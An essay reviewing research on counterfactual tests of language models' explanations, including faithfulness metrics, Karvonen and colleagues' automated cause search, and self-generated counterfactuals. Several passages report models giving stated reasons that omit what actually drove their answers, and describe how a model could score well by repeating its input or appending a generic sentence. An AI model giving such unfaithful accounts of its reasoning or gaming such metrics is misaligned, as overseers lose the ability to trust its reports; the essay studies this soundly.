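Lemberger and Saillenfest consider the two columns well aligned, and the aspects come in the same order in both. But the method overestimates the effect of service by almost half. For individual reviews, its estimates of effect size were better than those from matching by predicted concepts (an error of 0.41 against 0.49), but its estimates of direction were slightly worse (0.87 against 0.83).

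They also tested it on synthetic sentences in which a program could change a person's gender exactly. When gender and the mood label were unrelated in the training data, the classifier made the same prediction from the new vector as from the edited sentence 82.7% of the time. When the two were correlated, the rate fell to 71.8%. The method is therefore less reliable in the cases where people would most want to check for bias.

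With the unrelated data, editing the sentences shifted the classifier's probabilities by an average of 0.159, but the method estimated only 0.013. Gender may have had almost no consistent effect, since the classifier could have been reacting to the particular words swapped. But 0.013 is far too low as an estimate of how much the edits shifted the probabilities for those sentences.

Concept erasure is simpler because it removes the information about a concept without replacing it. It can estimate how a model's prediction changes if a review stops mentioning the food, but not how it changes if the food goes from bad to good. One erasure method tied for the best estimate of the direction of effects in the original CEBaB tests. Another had an error of 0.65 on LIBERTy's symptom data, compared with 0.36 for the best matching method.

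*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) extends this kind of intervention to models that generate text. It adds a prompt about one aspect to the end of each review and works with the model's internal state at that point. This requires access to the model's internal vectors. A tester who can use a model only through a company's website can change only the text it receives.

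## Testing language models' explanations by editing their prompts

Editing the prompt is also enough to test explanations that a language model writes in ordinary sentences. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted words that changed a model's prediction, then checked whether its new explanation mentioned them. If it doesn't, the explanation has left out something that affected the prediction.

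Suppose a model correctly predicts that "A woman is reading a book in the park" entails "A woman is reading outdoors". A tester changes the second sentence to "A woman is sideways reading outdoors". The model's prediction changes to "neutral", and its generated explanation is that the park might be indoors. The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "sideways".

The explanation is clearly wrong, but the meaning of "sideways" may not be the cause either. The new sentence is odd English, and perhaps any misplaced adverb would have had the same effect. If so, an accurate explanation would be that the sentence is garbled, but that explanation would also fail the test, whereas one that treated "sideways" as a fact about the woman would pass.

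If a model is erratic on odd text, a search that keeps only the insertions that change its prediction will collect a disproportionate number of odd ones. The failure rate of the model's explanations is then measured largely on strange sentences and may not apply to normal ones. Researchers can check for this by trying other words in the same place. If "happily" leaves the prediction unchanged but "thus" and "upward" both change it, the oddness is probably responsible.

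The scoring can also mislead. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the test to models that answer questions about photographs, by removing an object and checking whether the explanations mention it. Let $\Delta_i = 1$ if the prediction changes and $M_i = 1$ if an explanation mentions the object. The score over $N$ examples is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_i (1 - M_i)$$

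If only 10% of the edits change the prediction, a model that never mentions the edits still scores 0.90. A model can also score well by repeating the whole input in every explanation. In 2024, Siegel, Camburu and colleagues proposed a better measure, the correlation between how much an edit shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. On one set of photographs, explanations written after the answer averaged 0.95 on the first measure and 0.30 on the second, while reasoning written before the answer averaged 0.93 and 0.20.

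### Searching for the cause of an unexpected answer

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, mostly avoid planted words. They start from unexpected behaviour in real conversations and look for its cause as follows:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator, the language model Claude Opus 4.6, picks out an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question to detect it.
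3. The investigator tests possible causes with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a third model applies the same question to every response.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

Because the question is fixed before the edits, the investigator can't redefine the behaviour to suit the results.

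In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number by "max" and adds "min", so with the values 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually treated "max" as the upper limit and gave the range as 2 to 9.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
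| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
| Rest of the program removed | 93% |

The investigator concluded that the names had misled Gemma. The first renaming alone would be weaker evidence, because any change to the code might have made Gemma read it more carefully. But using the names "upper" and "lower" changed the code just as much and helped far less.

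### The 50-point and 15-point limits

Karvonen and colleagues turn these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard claims in between.

The gap is needed because 30 responses give only a rough estimate. Suppose an edit lowers a behaviour's true rate from 65% to 35%, the 30-point change in the claim. By my calculation, the measured change would reach 50 points about 7% of the time and be 15 points or less about 11% of the time. The rule therefore excludes most such borderline edits instead of giving them a nearly arbitrary label. However, this makes the remaining claims easier to judge than claims about a random selection of edits would be. The rule also excludes some real causes, since an edit that eliminates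 a behaviour that occurs 40% of the time can't reach 50 points.

Choosing the largest changes from a dozen experiments also tends to select changes that were large by chance. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had an agent repeat each edit from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and kept the roughly 90% of claims that it could reproduce.

They then gave other models an original prompt and response, along with a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. They scored these ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim is rated higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. For claims about Gemma, GPT-5.5 scored 0.819, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.793. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity didn't improve any of these scores.

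Some of this success might come from the claims alone. The model that worded each edit wasn't given the edit's outcome, but the investigator's choice of edit could still carry information about the label. Giving a predictor only the claims, without the conversations, would measure this, as hypothesis-only classifiers did for SNLI, but Karvonen and colleagues don't report this test.

There is some indirect evidence that a model can learn to predict an edit's effect without using the choice of edit as a clue. Qwen3-8B was trained on claims about its own behaviour, then asked whether removing a user's stated opinion would change its verdict in a moral dispute. Every claim in this test describes the same kind of edit, so the choice of edit can't give away the answer. The trained model said yes in 82% of the cases where its verdict would change and 9% of those where it wouldn't. Before training,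 it had said yes to everything. It did less well on quiz questions with a planted hint, saying yes in 83% of the cases where its answer would change and 53% of those where it wouldn't.

Training a different model on the same claims about Qwen3-8B worked equally well. Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself therefore seem to rest on what anyone could learn from its past behaviour, and there is no sign that it has special access to its own decisions.

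### Mentioning a cue that made no difference

The planted hints also provide a fairer version of the insertion test. Karvonen and colleagues included cases where the hint changed the answer and cases where the model would have given the same answer without it. An accurate explanation should mention the hint only when the hint changed the answer. The table shows how often explanations of Qwen3.5-397B's answers attributed them to the hint.

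| Explanation written by | Opinion, changed answer | Opinion, no effect | Quiz hint, changed answer | Quiz hint, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained to explain itself | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the response | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

Opus would have a perfect score if it were judged only on cases where the user's opinion affected the answer. But it cited that opinion as the reason every time, so its explanations couldn't distinguish answers that the opinion had changed from answers that simply agreed with it.

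Stated opinions also occur naturally in prompts, so they avoid the problem with "sideways". Some of the quiz hints are less natural, such as a comment that marks the correct answer and includes an instruction to the user not to show it to the model.

### Whether an edit isolates its stated cause

An edit can change a model's behaviour for a reason other than the one the investigator gives. Given a tabloid headline about an actor from *Gilligan's Island* who "Gave The Crew More Than Expected", Gemma wrote a story about his secret charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" stopped it from writing about charity. The investigator's explanation was that "Crew" names a definite group of people who could receive gifts, whereas "Fans" is vague.

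That may be right, but the words also differ in other ways. An actor works alongside a crew and performs for fans, so "gave the fans more than expected" suggests a good performance. To separate the two explanations, an investigator could try "Viewers of Episode Nine", a definite group that the actor also performs for. If the charity story didn't return, that would count against the first explanation.

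Some edits are cleaner because they add no words. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, and it wrote in its reasoning that it picked *Phineas and Ferb* because the show was a big hit. It picked the show in all 30 responses when the title came first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when the title came last. Moving a title doesn't make the show less famous or the prompt less natural, so this is strong evidence that the stated reason was at least incomplete.

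Karvonen and colleagues had a language model flag edits that changed several things at once, and this filter removed about 10% of the claims. The paper doesn't report having people check how many such edits the filter missed. Repeating an edit in new words also helps, because an accidental change in the first version probably won't recur. Repetition wouldn't help with "Crew" and "Fans", where the other differences come with the words themselves.

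Missed edits would affect the investigator's explanations more than the prediction scores, because a statement like "Replacing 'Crew' with 'Fans' would change the story" is true whatever the reason for the change. Karvonen and colleagues use only measured outcomes like this one as labels, and warn that many of the explanations are probably partly wrong.

### Counterfactuals that a model writes about its own decisions

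A model can also generate the edit itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) prompted ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024 to classify a text, then to change as little of it as possible so that their prediction would flip. Each model then classified its edited text. The tasks were film-review sentiment and a two-label version of SNLI.

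The flip rate is the share of rewrites that changed the model's prediction. Closeness is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text, so 1 means no change. The last column gives the share of individual edits made to words that people had marked as evidence. I averaged closeness over the three prompts the researchers tried, as they did for the other two measures.

| Task and model | Flip rate | Closeness | Edits on marked evidence |
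|---|---|---|---|
| Films, Llama 1B | 4.2% | 0.70 | 33.4% |
| Films, Llama 70B | 89.3% | 0.89 | 50.0% |
| Films, Qwen 1.5B | 12.4% | 0.72 | 29.8% |
| Films, Qwen 72B | 87.3% | 0.85 | 58.5% |
| SNLI, Llama 1B | 19.8% | 0.75 | 25.7% |
| SNLI, Llama 70B | 88.5% | 0.78 | 50.5% |
| SNLI, Qwen 1.5B | 51.4% | 0.73 | 34.1% |
| SNLI, Qwen 72B | 93.6% | 0.76 | 49.8% |

The large models nearly always succeed in flipping their predictions, but 40% to 50% of their edits are outside the marked evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues measure faithfulness by the flip rate, which seems too generous to me.

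Suppose a model classifies a long review as negative because it complains about the plot. When asked for a counterfactual, the model adds "Still, this is the best film I have ever seen" to the end and then classifies the edited review as positive. The flip counts as a success and closeness is almost 1, but the edit leaves the complaint in place and doesn't show why the original review was classified as negative. The same sentence would probably flip most other negative reviews, so a model could approach a 100% flip rate without identifying the reason for any of its decisions.

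The evidence measure would detect this sentence because it falls outside the words people marked. Like any comparison with human highlights, though, the measure can penalise a model for relying on other words, and it needs a baseline, such as the score from editing random words. The smallest Llama made a third of its edits to film reviews on marked evidence while almost never flipping its prediction, so 50% may not be as high as it seems.

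A more direct check is to paste the inserted words into other reviews. If they flip the model's predictions on those reviews just as often, the words have a general effect that doesn't depend on the original review. A tester could also undo the changes one at a time to see which ones the original flip depended on.

One prompt asked the model to list the important words before changing them. This raised the share of edits on marked evidence in most settings. Kalyvas and colleagues say it also lowered faithfulness, but their table doesn't clearly support this. Averaged over all 20 combinations of model and task, the flip rate was about 62% with the basic prompt, 63% with the word list, and 65% when the model could see its earlier answer in the same conversation. The word list did lower the flip rate for the largest Qwen models, by up to 11 points on film reviews.

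### Screening a suspected cue on real text

A tester can first look for signs that a model relies on a cue by running it on unedited texts. Ravuru and Srivastava do this with examples where the cue suggests the wrong label. If BERT uses "never" as a sign of contradiction, it should wrongly predict contradiction more often for neutral or entailed pairs that contain "never" than for pairs that don't. They continue only if the rate is significantly higher with the cue.

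These texts are unedited, so the result can't come from an editing artefact. But pairs containing "never" may be harder in other ways, so a high error rate doesn't prove that the word caused the errors. The screen was also very lenient in practice. All ten suspected cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference, and all ten passed on a dataset of toxic comments. On IMDB reviews, eight word patterns passed, but editing them out later had no significant effect on BERT.

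Each cue comes with a short program that detects it. The one for negation returns "true" if the second sentence contains any of 21 words, including "not", "never" and "didn't". This is more reliable than asking a language model, since the best of three models agreed with such programs in 93.9% of cases, and in only 84.8% when a rule combined several conditions. The program also applies the same rule to the original and edited text, so inconsistent judgment can't affect the comparison.

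But a program detects only what its writer thought of. An edit from "never finished" to "failed to finish" passes the check, though the meaning is still negative. The negation rule as published is also case-sensitive, so it would miss "No" at the start of a sentence unless the text was lowercased first. And a rule can't easily describe a cue such as a sarcastic tone.

The editing test that follows the screen needs enough examples. One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, correlated strongly with contradiction but failed the editing test on both models. Removing it still lowered the probability BERT assigned to contradiction by an average of 7.4 points across 27 pairs, about as much as removing ordinary negation did across 421 pairs (7.9 points). The cue may have failed only because the sample was too small.

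### What a rewrite that changes nothing would subtract

Even with a good rule, the editor may alter more than the cue. To measure this, the photograph study ran 500 images through the same image editor with an instruction to preserve everything. It then compared the resulting shift in one model's output, Qwen3.5-9B's, with the shift after removing an object from the same images. The shift is the total change in the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

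| Measure | Nothing removed | Object removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift, answer given first | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.061 |
| Average shift, reasoning given first | 0.079 | 0.138 | 0.059 |
| Predictions changed, answer given first | 3.6% | 9.4% | 5.8 points |
| Predictions changed, reasoning given first | 8.0% | 13.8% | 5.8 points |

The researchers conclude that artefacts alone can't explain the effect of removing an object, which is right. But reconstruction alone produced a shift 36% as large as removal did when the model answered first, and 57% as large when it reasoned first. Without the control, the model would seem much more sensitive to missing objects when it reasons first. After subtraction, there is no real difference. (Some of the larger shift may come from the reasoning, which the model writes again for each image, and not from the image editor.)

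A text version would have the same editor rewrite each prompt while keeping all its content, including the suspected cause. Let $f(x)$ be the rate of a behaviour for the original prompt, $f(x_0)$ the rate after this neutral rewrite, and $f(x_c)$ the rate after a rewrite that removes the cause. Then

$$f(x_c) - f(x) = \big[f(x_c) - f(x_0)\big] + \big[f(x_0) - f(x)\big]$$

The left side is the effect that testers usually report. The last bracket is the effect of rewriting, and subtracting it from the left side leaves the comparison between the two rewrites. The following invented example uses 30 responses per prompt.

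| Prompt | Responses with the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original | 26 (87%) |
| Rewritten, everything kept | 20 (67%) |
| Rewritten, suspected cause removed | 8 (27%) |

The usual comparison gives an effect of 60 points, so the claim would count as true under Karvonen and colleagues' rule. Rewriting accounts for 20 of those points and the suspected cause for the other 40, which would put the claim in the middle range that the rule discards. Correcting for rewriting doesn't add sampling noise, because the original prompt cancels out and the result still compares two sets of 30 responses.

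The subtraction should keep the direction of each change. If rewriting raises a rate by 10 points and removing the cause lowers it by 10, the usual comparison shows no effect, while the corrected one shows the 10-point drop. Measures that ignore direction, like the shifts in the photograph study, can be subtracted only approximately. Direction also matters for Ravuru and Srivastava, who describe their measured effect as an upper limit on what each cue contributes. That limit would be too low if the editor's other changes pushed the prediction the opposite way.

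The neutral rewrite should be a paraphrase that changes about as many words as the real edit, and a detection rule can confirm that the cue is still there. An editor told to change nothing may return the text word for word, and there would then be no effect to subtract. Like rewriting a review twice, though, this control can't remove the effect of other changes that the editor makes only when it removes the cue.

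### Reading a sample of the edits

People can catch some of the errors that automatic filters miss. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* checked 141 random examples by hand and found that the edit and its description were correct in 124 of them (87.9%). Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 82% and 92%. At 87.9%, about 640 of the 5,307 image pairs in the two datasets would have a faulty edit or description, even though automatic filters had already rejected more than half the candidates. The language model that decided whether an explanation mentioned the object was right in 92.2% of the examples.

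Ravuru and Srivastava had one person read 100 edited texts that their automatic checks had accepted. The cue was gone in 98 and the correct label was unchanged in 94. Five of the six label errors were among the 50 inference pairs. These five edits had moved the pair towards "neutral", for example by softening "never" to "rarely".

The measured effects are small enough for errors in 10% of the edits to matter. If 10% of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and each lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 60 points, they would lower the average by 6 points, compared with a total measured effect of 7.9 points for negation. This is close to a worst case, since the five doubtful edits were borderline and a more lenient reader would have accepted them all.

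RoBERTa's results also suggest that label errors aren't the main cause for every cue. For three of the contradiction cues, the same edited pairs significantly lowered BERT's probability but not RoBERTa's. If the edits had changed the correct label, they should have affected both models.

An audit is more useful if readers also check for changes unrelated to the label or the cue, which Ravuru and Srivastava's reader didn't do. To measure how often such changes occur, a second reader could list every difference between the two texts without being told which difference was intended.
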